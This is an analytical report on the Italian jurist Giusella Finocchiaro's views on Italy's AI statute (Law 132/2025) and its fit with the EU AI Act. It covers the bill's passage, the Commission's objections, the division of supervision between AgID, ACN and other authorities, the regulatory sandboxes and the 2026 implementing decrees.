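# Giusella Finocchiaro on Italy's artificial intelligence law and the EU AI Act

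## Finocchiaro, the AI Act and the making of the Italian law

Giusella Finocchiaro is an Italian jurist who teaches private law and the law of the internet and artificial intelligence at the University of Bologna and runs a law practice. She has written twice about Italy's general statute on AI, Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 (Law 132/2025). In May 2025, while the statute was still a bill, she sent a written submission to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. In October 2025, as the law took effect, the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* ran her column on it. By then Italy already had rules on AI under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which binds companies and public bodies in every member state whether or not a national parliament acts. Much of her commentary therefore concerns what remained for an Italian statute to do.

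### Career and earlier writings

Finocchiaro has worked on fitting Italian law to an EU regulation before. According to the Università di Bologna's profile *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, she chaired the commission that drafted, for the Ministry of Justice, the decree adapting Italian law to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. From 2014 to 2022 she also chaired the e-commerce group of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law.

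Finocchiaro's main earlier text on the subject, *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2022), dates from when the AI Act was still a European Commission proposal. It begins with the difficulty of defining AI. She preferred Alan Turing's approach of comparing results, so that if we call a process intelligent when a person carries it out, we can call it intelligent when a machine does. But on that test almost anything might fall under an AI law, so a legislator has to choose between regulating AI as a whole (the "horizontal" approach) and regulating its effects sector by sector. A workshop that UNCITRAL held in Rome in 2019 with UNIDROIT, an international institute for private law, favoured a few simple rules in limited areas, and saw liability for damage as one of the few fields where new rules were desirable. The EU instead chose the horizontal approach. Finocchiaro explains this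 largely by geopolitics, arguing that because Europe is not among the big producers of AI, it competes with the United States and China in producing rules and hopes that other countries will copy them.

She welcomed the attempt but found the design rigid. Under the GDPR, the organisation that handles the data must assess the risk, choose suitable measures and be able to prove that it did so, so the assessment can change with the technology. Under the AI proposal, the legislator instead decides in advance which systems are high-risk and how to treat them, and so regulates future applications from a present-day perspective. Later events partly support her view. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the class that includes large language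 models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The addition could also be evidence that the scheme can adapt, and she acknowledges in her article that the proposal provided for revisions.

She also worried about the cost of the plans, certificates, notifications and technical documentation that the proposal required from both large companies and start-ups. These are a nuisance for a large company but a heavy expense for a start-up. She saw a particular danger for Italy, with its small firms and researchers. The proposal left it to the member states to reduce the burden through support for small businesses and through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where developers can build and test AI systems for a limited time.

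Finocchiaro's most serious complaint was that the proposal appealed constantly to dignity and fundamental rights but gave people harmed by AI systems no new legal tool, only the rights already in the GDPR. It also put off the hardest problem, a new model of liability for damage caused by AI. A companion directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, dealt only with the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Finocchiaro saw the proposal as essentially an administrative framework for putting products on the market, with standards bodies still to supply the technical content. The final AI Act does somewhat better on remedies. Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority (the body that inspects AI systems on the market and enforces the rules), and Article 86 creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Her point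 about liability still stands, because neither article provides for compensation.

Il Mulino published Finocchiaro's book *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* ("Artificial intelligence: which rules?") in 2024. IRPA, an Italian research institute on public administration, describes it as a book of questions, with some possible answers, about the technology's rules and boundaries. *Il Sole 24 Ore* reviewed it on 7 April 2024, more than two weeks before the Italian cabinet approved the AI bill, so the book is background to her views on the bill, not a comment on it.

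Finocchiaro was also commenting on a law to which a commission of hers had contributed. Her October column, *Italian law is moving towards simplification, especially in the health sector* (Finocchiaro, 2025), credits the new deepfake offence to an AI commission "of which I am a member", but does not name it. According to Creatori di futuro's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, the bill drew on the work of two commissions at Palazzo Chigi, the prime minister's office. The under-secretary Alessio Butti wanted one for the national AI strategy, and the under-secretary Alberto Barachini wanted the other for AI's effect on publishing. The article places Paolo Benanti, who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, on both, and does not mention Finocchiaro. AgID (2023), the Agency for Digital Italy, presented the strategy committee as a support for government policy,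 so it is not an obvious source of a new criminal offence. Finocchiaro's commission may be one of these two or another body.

### The AI Act and its dates

EU legislation comes mainly in two forms. A directive sets a goal, and each member state has to pass its own law to reach it. A regulation applies directly, without a national law to implement it, so Italian courts can use it as they would an Italian statute. If an Italian law conflicts with it, the regulation prevails. The Camera dei deputati's dossier *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by parliament's research staff, traces this rule in Italy to the Constitutional Court's 1984 *Granital* judgment. According to the dossier, the AI bill can therefore address only matters specific to Italy, points that the AI Act does not expressly cover, and choices that the Act leaves to member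 states.

The AI Act sorts systems by the risk their use creates. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists four levels, while Finocchiaro's article had three because it combined the bottom two. At the top level are nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but subject to most of the duties. They include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and must build in risk management, event logs and means for human oversight. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. For instance, chatbot users must know that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems, the great majority, are subject to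 no specific obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, depending on their capabilities.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages, and some of the stages have moved. The cause is the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026 that the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the bulk of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The European Parliament's timeline, with its October 2026 update, gives these dates:

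| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a working regulatory sandbox |
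| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The preamble to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union attributes the delay partly to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities and partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published a single standard. In 2022 Finocchiaro had warned that the proposal gave these bodies considerable power. She did not predict that their lateness would help delay the central part of the regulation, but the delay is a practical consequence of the same dependence on them. The preamble also acknowledges that compliance has cost more than expected and extends some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, which fits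 her second criticism rather well.

Italy's Law 132/2025 names the authorities that will supervise high-risk systems, but under the new timetable the main rules they will enforce will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### From the cabinet draft to the final vote

Giorgia Meloni's government approved the AI bill, which then had 26 articles, on 23 April 2024, about six weeks after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act. Creatori di futuro describes weeks of work between ministries, with particular discussion of copyright inside Palazzo Chigi. It also describes the late addition of up to a billion euros for investment in start-ups and other small companies, which Meloni had announced in March but the first drafts lacked. The draft also required television, radio and streaming services to visibly label content made with AI. The final law doesn't include that duty, and its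 chapter on "protection of users" and copyright has only one article, on copyright.

The government presented the bill to the Senate, the upper house, on 20 May 2024. On 4 November, the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, its formal warning that a draft national law may breach EU law (Burelli, 2025). The Senate passed an amended text on 20 March 2025 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's committees for transport and telecommunications and for productive activities began examining it on 16 April (Camera dei deputati, *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari*, 2025). Finocchiaro's submission went to these committees in May. This report cites no earlier detailed statement by her on the bill.

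The Chamber approved the bill, with further changes, on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The figures come from Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a paper by the deputies of the opposition Democratic Party, who voted against the bill. They claim credit for several changes, including the removal of a general requirement to use servers in Italy and an amendment against obligations beyond those in EU law. Their chief complaint was that the bill provided no money. They were close to right, at least about public offices. The law requires the administration to manage with existing resources, and the only exception to its no-new-costs clause is €300,000 a year, in 2025 and 2026, for AI experiments at the foreign ministry. The billion euros for companies comes from an existing venture capital fund.

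Both houses of the Italian parliament must approve the same text, so the bill went back to the Senate. The Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) records the final approval on 17 September 2025. President Sergio Mattarella signed the law on 23 September, the official gazette published it two days later, and it came into force on 10 October. Finocchiaro's law firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, posted her column the same day.

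### The layout of Law 132/2025

The law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has 28 articles in six chapters. Articles 1 to 6 set out principles, require parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and exempt national security. Articles 7 to 18 are mostly organised by sector, covering health care and medical research, employment, the professions, public administration and the courts. Articles 19 to 24 cover the national AI strategy and investment, and designate AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as the AI authorities. Article 25 amends copyright law, and Article 26 amends criminal law, adding the deepfake offence. The last two articles contain financial and final provisions.

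Finocchiaro's column sorts the Italian law's provisions by their relation to the AI Act. The law makes the choices about authorities and sandboxes that the EU left to national legislators; it adds some new rules, mainly on health research and deepfakes; and it reaffirms that the person who uses AI remains responsible. Her grouping is a helpful introduction to a rather miscellaneous statute, but she does not discuss the rules on children or employment, or the large share of the law that instructs the government to draft further legislation.

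Those instructions are in Articles 16 and 24. They gave the government twelve months to adopt legislative decrees, which are acts with the force of law within limits that parliament sets. The decrees fall into three groups, which are to regulate the data and algorithms that developers use to train AI, adapt Italian law to the AI Act, and deal with the unlawful development and use of AI. The last group includes civil liability. The government must provide ways to protect people whom AI has harmed, possibly by changing who has to prove what, depending on how the AI Act classifies the system. So when Law 132/2025 took effect, Italy had still not filled the gap that Finocchiaro had pointed out in the EU's proposal in 2022, and parliament had left the government to do it. The cabinet gave draft decrees a preliminary reading on 10 June 2026. According to a summary carried by ANCE (2026), the Italian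 builders' association, their aims include effective access to justice in cases of harm, and parliamentary committees, the regions and the independent authorities still had to examine them.

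## How much room EU law leaves to a national AI law

In her submission of May 2025, Finocchiaro begins with the EU's effort to build a single digital market, where a company should be able to offer the same service in every member state under the same rules. Differing national rules are incompatible with such a market, since each difference gives companies a reason to build a separate product or stay out of a country. Italy was therefore legislating in an area that EU law already covered, through the AI Act and rules on data protection, copyright and liability. This left the Italian parliament with the choices that member states make under the AI Act, such as which authorities to designate, and with matters that the Act does not harmonise. Finocchiaro took the same view of the finished law in her October column, writing that it "naturally moves within the framework" that the EU had set.

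The room left for Italian law depends on how much EU law already covers, which differs across the four fields. The AI Act and the GDPR are regulations, while EU law on copyright and on liability for defective products consists mostly of directives, which leave more to Italian statutes. No EU law specifically covers fault-based claims over AI, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive it had proposed in 2022.

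Lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act itself limits national law. Under maximum harmonisation a member state may not go beyond the EU rule, even to protect people better, whereas under minimum harmonisation it may. Burelli, who researches EU law at the University of Milan, takes the choice of a regulation as a sign of maximum harmonisation in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025). But he
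 adds that the Act leaves member states so much room that strictly speaking it fits neither category. The first recital rules out national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act authorises those restrictions, while Article 2(11) lets member states protect workers more strongly than the Act does. So Finocchiaro's argument is strongest where the Act lays down a precise duty for companies that sell AI, and weakest in employment.

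### The Commission's detailed opinion

The European Commission checked parts of the bill against EU law six months before Finocchiaro wrote her submission. She does not discuss the Commission's opinion, although that opinion is the closest thing to an official test of her argument.

The opinion was part of a procedure under Directive (EU) 2015/1535. A member state that plans a technical rule, or a rule on online services, must send the draft to the Commission and wait three months before adopting it. A state that ignores a detailed opinion risks infringement proceedings, which can reach the EU Court of Justice. Italy notified the bill on 2 August 2024, according to Agrati (2025) in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*. The Commission replied in November.

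Accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli, working from an annex to the Chamber's record of 11 November 2024, reports that it concerned two provisions, Article 5(1)(d) on data centres and Article 23 on labelling. The legal grounds she gives are her own analysis. Faini, a researcher in legal informatics at the Università Telematica Pegaso, cites the opinion by its number, C(2024) 7814, in *Osservazioni e proposte* (2025). In Faini's account, the Commission also commented on penalties, on the independence of the supervisory authority and on the government's mandate to legislate about unlawful uses of AI. Both accounts could be right if the Commission added remarks to its formal objections. The procedure covers only technical rules, so the lack of a comment on another article does not mean the Commission approved it.

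Article 5(1)(d) originally directed public bodies to steer their purchasing platforms towards AI suppliers that keep and process "critical" data in data centres on Italian territory. Burelli found the word "critical" too vague. Her larger concern was free movement, since a French or Dutch data centre would be at a disadvantage because of its location. The Senate changed "critical" to "strategic" and allowed public bodies to prefer such suppliers instead of requiring them to. Agrati, a research fellow at Milan, thinks this is an improvement but doesn't solve the problem, because the rule still encourages officials to treat suppliers differently by location.

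She is right, and a better fix was available. Three amendments proposed in the Senate, which Burelli mentions, would have added "or of a member state of the European Union" after "national territory". This would have kept data within the EU without favouring Italy over other member states, but Parliament kept the national preference.

### A labelling duty on top of the AI Act

Article 23 overlapped more with the AI Act. It would have amended Italy's audiovisual media code to require a mark at the beginning and end of the transmission for content that AI had created or altered, even in part. According to the wording Agrati quotes, the mark could be a watermark, but it had to be clearly visible and include the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI. Audio content needed a spoken announcement or a suitable technology. Video-sharing platforms also had to give uploaders a way to declare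 that they had used AI.

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a chatbot that makes short videos to customers throughout the EU. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company to design the chatbot so that users know they are dealing with AI, and to make its videos detectable as artificial. The company can do this second part by embedding a mark in the file that software can read but viewers can't see. A customer who publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is one. The Act does not specify any letters the disclosure must use or where on the screen it must appear.

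If an Italian streaming service had shown one of the videos, the hidden mark would not have been enough under the draft Article 23. Someone would also have had to put "IA" on the picture twice. The company could have left this to its customers or added an Italian setting to the product. A similar German law would presumably have required "KI". With enough laws of this kind, the company could no longer sell the same product across the EU, the outcome Finocchiaro's argument is meant to rule out.

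The company could have argued in court that the AI Act overrides the Italian duty. Agrati points out that the dispute would start earlier, with an official who has both texts but, unlike a judge, cannot refer a question to the EU Court. She expects officials to apply the Italian rule because it is closer to hand, and companies to bear the cost and delay of a lawsuit.

Burelli saw a plain conflict with Article 50 of the AI Act, because the Italian rule either added duties or repeated existing ones, and a member state may do neither when a regulation applies directly. She calls the additions gold-plating, the usual term for national requirements on top of EU ones. Her comparison of Article 23 with Article 53 of the AI Act is less persuasive, since the paragraph she cites is about model providers' copyright policies. But Article 50(6), which Burelli and Agrati do not discuss because they rely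 on paragraphs 1, 2 and 4, preserves other transparency duties in national law for deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in their work. Italy could have used it to defend a duty on the streaming service, though hardly one on the company that makes the chatbot.

The Senate deleted Article 23, so no court had to decide the question. Agrati considers the deletion the most significant change that followed the opinion.

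### Four more suspected breaches

Burelli listed four other provisions that she thought incompatible with the AI Act. The article numbers are those of the original bill.

| Provision | Burelli's objection | Outcome in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2: an Italian definition of "AI models" | Broader than the AI Act's definition of general-purpose models | The Senate replaced it with a reference to the AI Act |
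| Article 7(3): duty to inform patients about the benefits of an AI system and the logic of its decisions | Goes beyond the AI Act and the GDPR | The Senate cut it down to a right to know that AI is in use |
| Article 14: courts may use AI only to organise work and for legal research | Restricts systems that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk | The Senate dropped the closed list and reserved decisions on law, facts and evidence to judges |
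| Article 22: mandate for the government to regulate unlawful uses of AI | The AI Act already covers the matter, and member states may only set penalties | The mandate stayed, as part of Article 24 |

Burelli wrongly expected Parliament to remove the mandate on unlawful uses. Elsewhere the Senate moved in the direction she wanted, though sometimes only a little. The bill at first permitted professionals such as lawyers to use AI only for supporting tasks. After the Senate's revision, their use of AI must be "aimed at" such tasks only. Agrati sees the new wording as more permissive, though it still includes the word "only".

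The objections about patients and courts depend on whether a rule for one sector falls outside the AI Act, a question that also matters for Finocchiaro. Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU Court, argued in *Airbnb Ireland* that a regulation does not block national rules outside its scope. Burelli replies that this does not help Italy, because the AI Act is horizontal and applies to every use of AI except those it expressly excludes, such as military ones. If so, there are very few matters that the Act "does not harmonise". But the Act can apply to all sectors without settling every question within them. A doctor's duty to inform a patient can belong to the law of medical practice even when it concerns software. The original limit on courts was harder to defend, because it ruled out whole uses of AI regardless of the Act's risk categories.

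### The dispute over definitions

The argument about definitions continued after the Senate's new Article 2. Burelli (2026), in *Commento all'art. 2*, notes that the AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". The Italian law now applies that definition to the shorter term. Yet it uses "AI model" in Articles 1 and 5 and "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3, so a reader may think the two terms mean different things. The practical harm is probably small. A program that only looks for tumours on X-rays is not a general-purpose model, but it will normally be part of an AI "system", which the law covers separately.

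Burelli objects more strongly to the Italian law's definition of "data" as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, including recordings. The AI Act defines training data, test data, biometric data and several other kinds separately, and takes its definition of personal data from the GDPR. She thinks a general national definition conflicts with both. Her objection seems overstated, because the Italian wording matches the definition in the EU's own Data Governance Act of 2022. The national definition may still confuse someone who has to work out which definition applies to a particular dataset.

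Bertolini (2025), in *Audizione al Parlamento del 6 Maggio 2025*, traces the problem to the AI Act's own definitions, which he considers broad and generic. He appeared before the Chamber's committees on behalf of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry. He is most concerned about the definition of a high-risk system, because most of the duties on companies depend on it. An Italian law that refers to these definitions avoids a conflict with EU law but keeps their uncertainty.

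### The two safeguard clauses

Two general clauses in Law 132/2025 should keep it within the limits of EU law. One of them, Article 1(2), requires courts and officials to interpret and apply the law in conformity with the AI Act. The government's draft had referred only to EU law in general, and Parliament amended it to name the AI Act. Burelli (2026), in *Commento all’art. 1*, approves of the amendment and explains that the link is dynamic, so later changes to the AI Act also affect how the Italian law is interpreted. The Digital Omnibus on AI, whose amendments La Porta (2026) sets out, soon made such changes.

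But Burelli also considers the clause superfluous, since the AI Act prevails in Italy without it. Worse, a reader might conclude that the Act applies because the Italian parliament agreed to it. The EU Court addressed a similar concern in 1973, when it ruled against Italy for reproducing European regulations in national rules, which left it unclear where the rules came from and when they took effect. In a 2018 judgment against Denmark, the Court said that a national measure implementing a regulation must not obstruct the regulation's direct application or conceal its European origin, and must stay within the discretion that the regulation grants.

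Article 1(2), the clause on interpretation, names the AI Act in full, so it does not seem to conceal anything. It may even help the officials whom Agrati worries about, because they will see a reference to the AI Act in the text they open first. The charge of concealment fits Article 1(1) better, because that provision restates aims of the AI Act, such as human-centred AI, as aims of the Italian law.

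Article 3(5) provides that the law creates no new obligations, beyond those in the AI Act, for AI systems and general-purpose models. Other Italian laws still apply, so a company like the one in Lyon cannot assume that complying with the AI Act is enough in Italy. Bertolini told the committees that the AI Act is mainly a law on product safety, and that national law applies to a product once it has passed its checks. His example is software that tracks employees. A system may satisfy every requirement of the AI Act and still be unlawful in an Italian office if the employer has neither a union agreement nor permission from the labour inspectorate.

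The clause also seems inconsistent with the rest of the statute, which, for example, requires professionals to tell clients that they use AI and gives patients a similar right to know. The best way to reconcile the two is to read Article 3(5) narrowly, as a promise that Italy will not add to the technical duties of those who develop and sell AI. On this reading, the promise does not extend to employers, doctors and lawyers who use the systems. A parliamentary briefing of December 2025, which Burelli quotes, supports the narrow reading by describing the aim as avoiding extra compliance burdens on providers and models.

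### The case for rethinking the bill

The committees that received Finocchiaro's submission also heard Faini and Bertolini on 6 May 2025. Bertolini accepted the bill's premise and asked for better coordination with existing Italian law, especially labour law. He also wanted the copyright article to specify what counts as a human creative contribution and how much of it a work needs.

Faini doubted that Italy should have an AI law at that moment. She argued that AI calls for rules above the national level, and that even Europe may be too small a unit when companies offer the same systems worldwide. She thought a national law could be useful later, with a different structure, once the AI Act was fully in operation and its gaps were visible. If Parliament went ahead, she said, it should limit the government's mandate to points that the AI Act does not cover or leaves to member states. Finocchiaro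 describes the room for national law in similar terms, but Faini used the point as a reason to narrow the bill.

Finocchiaro also thought many of the bill's provisions were too general to enforce. The bill required professionals to inform their clients, but did not specify how, or what would happen if they failed to. She warned that a law without funding might not be put into practice, as had happened with parts of Italy's digital administration code for lack of funds and training.

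Before the hearings, Burelli (2024), in *Prime brevi considerazioni sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, had questioned whether the bill was opportune as well as whether it was lawful. A few months later she concluded that the parts she had examined would be superfluous even without the breaches, and that the motive for them was essentially political. Agrati added that an Italian law might be "already old" when it was passed, because the government had begun work before the EU adopted the AI Act and much of the Act still depended on further measures from the Commission.

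Events have only partly confirmed this. On 19 November 2025, less than six weeks after the Italian law took effect, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. But the Italian definitions of systems and models did not become outdated, because they refer to the AI Act. The criticism that the law is superfluous is also not fair to all of it, because Italy had to name its authorities in some legal act. It applies better to the opening articles, which mostly repeat principles already in the AI Act.

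### Finocchiaro on simplifying EU law

If EU law leaves little room for national AI rules, simplifying that law is mostly up to the EU, and Finocchiaro's later commentary focuses on EU lawmaking. On 22 December 2025, Studio Legale Finocchiaro posted "All'Europa servono strategia e visione nel legiferare" ("Europe needs strategy and vision in its lawmaking"). After EU negotiators finished their talks on the Digital Omnibus on AI, Finocchiaro (2026), in *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti*, described the EU's digital legislation as overabundant, fragmentary and at times incoherent, and asked how many rules it takes to simplify other rules.

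She thinks the Commission's two simplification proposals deliver far less than they promised. The AI proposal brought adjustments, such as the ban on "nudification" tools and a new legal basis for correcting bias. The companion proposal on data and privacy gathers scattered rules into one text, which she counts as progress, and she welcomes its single entry point for reporting security incidents. But on anonymisation, which matters a great deal to scientific research, it merely refers to other rules. Her verdict is fair on the content of the AI proposal but less fair on the timetable, which her column does not mention. The new law postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, a considerable change for the companies concerned.

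Finocchiaro gives two reasons why simplification is so difficult. The first is that people confuse it with deregulation and fear that fewer rules mean weaker rights. She argues that protection depends on the quality and effectiveness of rules, not their number, and that fundamental rights must stay but protecting them does not require highly detailed regulation. The second is that those who apply the law habitually want a detailed rule for every case, and so give up interpreting the law themselves. Even the GDPR's reliance on organisations' own judgement, which she had contrasted with the AI proposal in 2022, has in her view almost disappeared under recommendations, guidelines and codes.

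Here she differs somewhat from the critics of the Italian bill. Faini wanted Parliament to specify how a professional should inform a client, and Bertolini wanted it to specify how much human creativity a protected work needs. Finocchiaro's column does not discuss either example, but its reasoning suggests leaving such questions to lawyers and courts. The law would then be uncertain until the courts ruled, and small firms, whose compliance costs worried her in 2022, would find it hard to wait.

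## The choices left to Italy: authorities and regulatory sandboxes

Finocchiaro writes in her October column that the AI Act left Italy to choose its supervisory authorities and create regulatory sandboxes. Both were mandatory, and Article 70 of the Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Italy missed that deadline by about ten weeks, as its law took effect that October.

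### Who supervises what

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority deals with the systems themselves, and can demand documents, investigate, and order a company to correct or withdraw a product. A member state may create new bodies for these jobs or use existing ones, so long as they have enough money and expert staff and exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

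Article 20 of Law 132/2025 gives the role of notifying authority to AgID, which has mostly worked on digitising public offices. ACN, which dates from 2021 and protects the country's networks from attack, becomes the market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point for the EU. The financial supervisors Banca d'Italia (the central bank), Consob (securities markets) and Ivass (insurance) remain responsible for their own fields.

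If a bank in Bologna builds software to decide which customers can have a loan, that software is high-risk under the AI Act, which lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts software that only detects fraud. The Act lets the bank carry out the conformity assessment of its loan software itself, without an outside organisation, so AgID has no part in it. The bank must also assess the effects on its customers' fundamental rights and send the result to its market surveillance authority. Under Article 74(6) that is Banca d'Italia, because the software is directly connected with a service that Banca d'Italia already supervises.

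If the bank buys the software from a technology company, Banca d'Italia would supervise the bank's use of it, while ACN would presumably supervise the company that made it. A customer who thinks the score is unfair may also complain to the Garante, the data protection authority. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely on it heavily. One refused loan could therefore involve three Italian authorities, and none of them would have power over the whole matter.

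Other systems have other supervisors. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) describes how Legislative Decree 179/2026 completed the list in October 2026. Under the decree and the AI Act, the division looks like this:

| High-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants for a private company | ACN |
| A bank's credit scoring | Banca d'Italia |
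| An insurer's pricing of life or health policies | Ivass |
| Facial recognition by the police; software that helps judges | Garante |
| AI inside machinery and other products that EU safety law covers | The bodies that already supervise those products |

Consob probably has the least to do at first, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include investment services.

### The risk of fragmentation

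In her May 2025 submission, Finocchiaro wrote that Italy could instead have created a new independent authority, as Spain did, or used the Garante or the communications regulator, AGCOM. She did not reject the government's choice, but she was concerned about fragmentation and asked for close coordination among the authorities. Her October column is even milder. In it, she lists the bodies and says they will have to coordinate with the Garante and AGCOM.

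The alternatives had limits. Any general AI authority would still have shared supervision with Banca d'Italia, because the AI Act assigns financial firms to their usual supervisor unless a member state arranges otherwise. Spain's new AI agency, AESIA, is an awkward model of independence because it comes under the digital ministry.

Law 132/2025 assigns coordination to a committee at the prime minister's office. Its permanent members are the heads of the two agencies and of the office's own digital department. The Garante has no permanent seat, though it is likely to share many cases with ACN. Giovanni De Gregorio, who teaches law and technology in Lisbon, discussed the number of authorities with Ruffilli (2026) in *Lo Stato deve dotarsi di tecnologie*. He did not want to centralise everything, but worried that so many authorities would need a great deal of coordination with each other, other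 member states and the EU institutions. Studio Cataldi thinks the parts fit together harmoniously. They do in the text of the law, but the example of the bank's software suggests that De Gregorio is closer to being right.

### Do the agencies have to be independent?

Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, raises a harsher objection than fragmentation, calling the supervisors "controllori del Governo", the government's controllers. There is a basis for this, since the prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, and AgID works under the supervision of the prime minister or a delegated minister. Parliament, by contrast, elects the four members of the Garante. In March 2024, before the cabinet approved the bill, the Garante told parliament and the government that it had the competence and independence needed to apply the AI Act.

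In its impact assessment for the bill, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the Italian government calls AgID and ACN "independent authorities" and defends choosing them by citing their existing expertise in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. The point about expertise is reasonable, but an agency is not independent if the prime minister can dismiss its head.

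Whether this breaches the AI Act depends on how the AI is used. Article 70 requires authorities to exercise their powers independently but does not expressly require them to be separate from the government. Article 74(8) is stricter about high-risk systems in policing, migration, the courts and elections. For these, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including freedom from outside instructions. In 2010 the EU Court applied a similar condition, "complete independence", to German data protection offices and held that government oversight breached it even without proof of interference. ACN would almost certainly fail that test.

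Law 132/2025 preserved the Garante's existing powers but did not name it as the market surveillance authority for these uses. Decree 179/2026 gave it that role. In a July 2026 opinion on the draft decree, Garante Privacy (2026) described its role as limited to the tasks in Article 74(8). It therefore received the tasks that EU law had more or less reserved for it, but not the general role it had sought.

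That removes the strongest legal objection, but the practical problem with other public uses of AI remains. If a ministry uses AI to decide who gets a welfare benefit, the system is high-risk but falls outside Article 74(8), and ACN supervises it, so an agency under the prime minister must investigate a ministry in the same government. A bank customer is better placed than a benefit claimant, because Banca d'Italia does not take orders from the cabinet.

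### Regulatory sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. A start-up with software for ranking job applicants, for instance, would apply to the authorities and agree with them on a plan for what to test, how long to test it and which safeguards to use. It would then train and test the software while officials advised it on the Act's requirements. Because the software uses personal data, the Garante would have to take part. The authorities could stop the test if they found a serious risk that the company could not reduce. At the end they would write a report, which the start-up could use to support its conformity assessment.

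The authorities also cannot fine the company for breaches of the AI Act during the test if it follows the plan and the officials' guidance in good faith, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Small firms normally pay nothing to take part. This partly answers Finocchiaro's 2022 complaint about the cost of compliance for start-ups, at least for those admitted to a sandbox.

In her October column, Finocchiaro calls the sandboxes "a great opportunity". Developers can use them to build systems for particular purposes, but she also wants industry, universities and researchers to use them to find out which rules are the most suitable and efficient. This fits her 2022 criticism that the EU's design was rigid. Italian officials can use their discretion and refrain from fines, but they cannot suspend the AI Act. If a test showed that one of its requirements was pointless, only the EU could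 change it.

Law 132/2025 makes AgID and ACN jointly responsible for setting up and running the sandboxes. They must consult the defence ministry about systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry about systems for the courts. Health research has its own rules. The original deadline for a working sandbox was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it by a year. Italy needed the extra time because the decree with the detailed rules did not take effect until 23 October.

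It is unconfirmed whether an Italian sandbox under the AI Act was operating in early December 2026. Italy has had a sandbox for financial technology since 2021, but a single-sector scheme does not satisfy Article 57, which requires national coverage.

Funding may be the bigger obstacle. The government's technical report on the June draft provides no new funds (Governo italiano, 2026), although the AI Act requires member states to give their sandboxes sufficient resources. Finocchiaro's warning about laws without funding applies more to sandboxes than to most of the statute, because every test needs officials who understand the system and have time to follow it.

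### The decrees of 2026

The two draft decrees that the cabinet considered in June 2026 are now law. Legislative Decree 160/2026, on police use of AI and on liability, received final cabinet approval on 4 August and took effect on 30 September. Legislative Decree 179/2026, on the authorities, appeared in the official gazette on 8 October, two days before the government's twelve-month deadline.

Decree 179/2026 matters most for enforcement. Law 132/2025 had made ACN responsible for inspections and penalties but left the government to define the detailed powers. The draft that went to the Senate in July, Governo italiano's *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), set out supervisory, inspection and penalty powers for both agencies. The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for most other breaches at €15 million or 3%.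 For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two figures. Each member state must set the procedure and decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

The decree also covers matters beyond supervision. Studio Cataldi reports that it sets rules on training and employment, and extends trade secret protection to the components that developers use to train AI. According to De Gregorio, the June text barred employers from basing hiring, dismissal or disciplinary penalties on automated processing alone.

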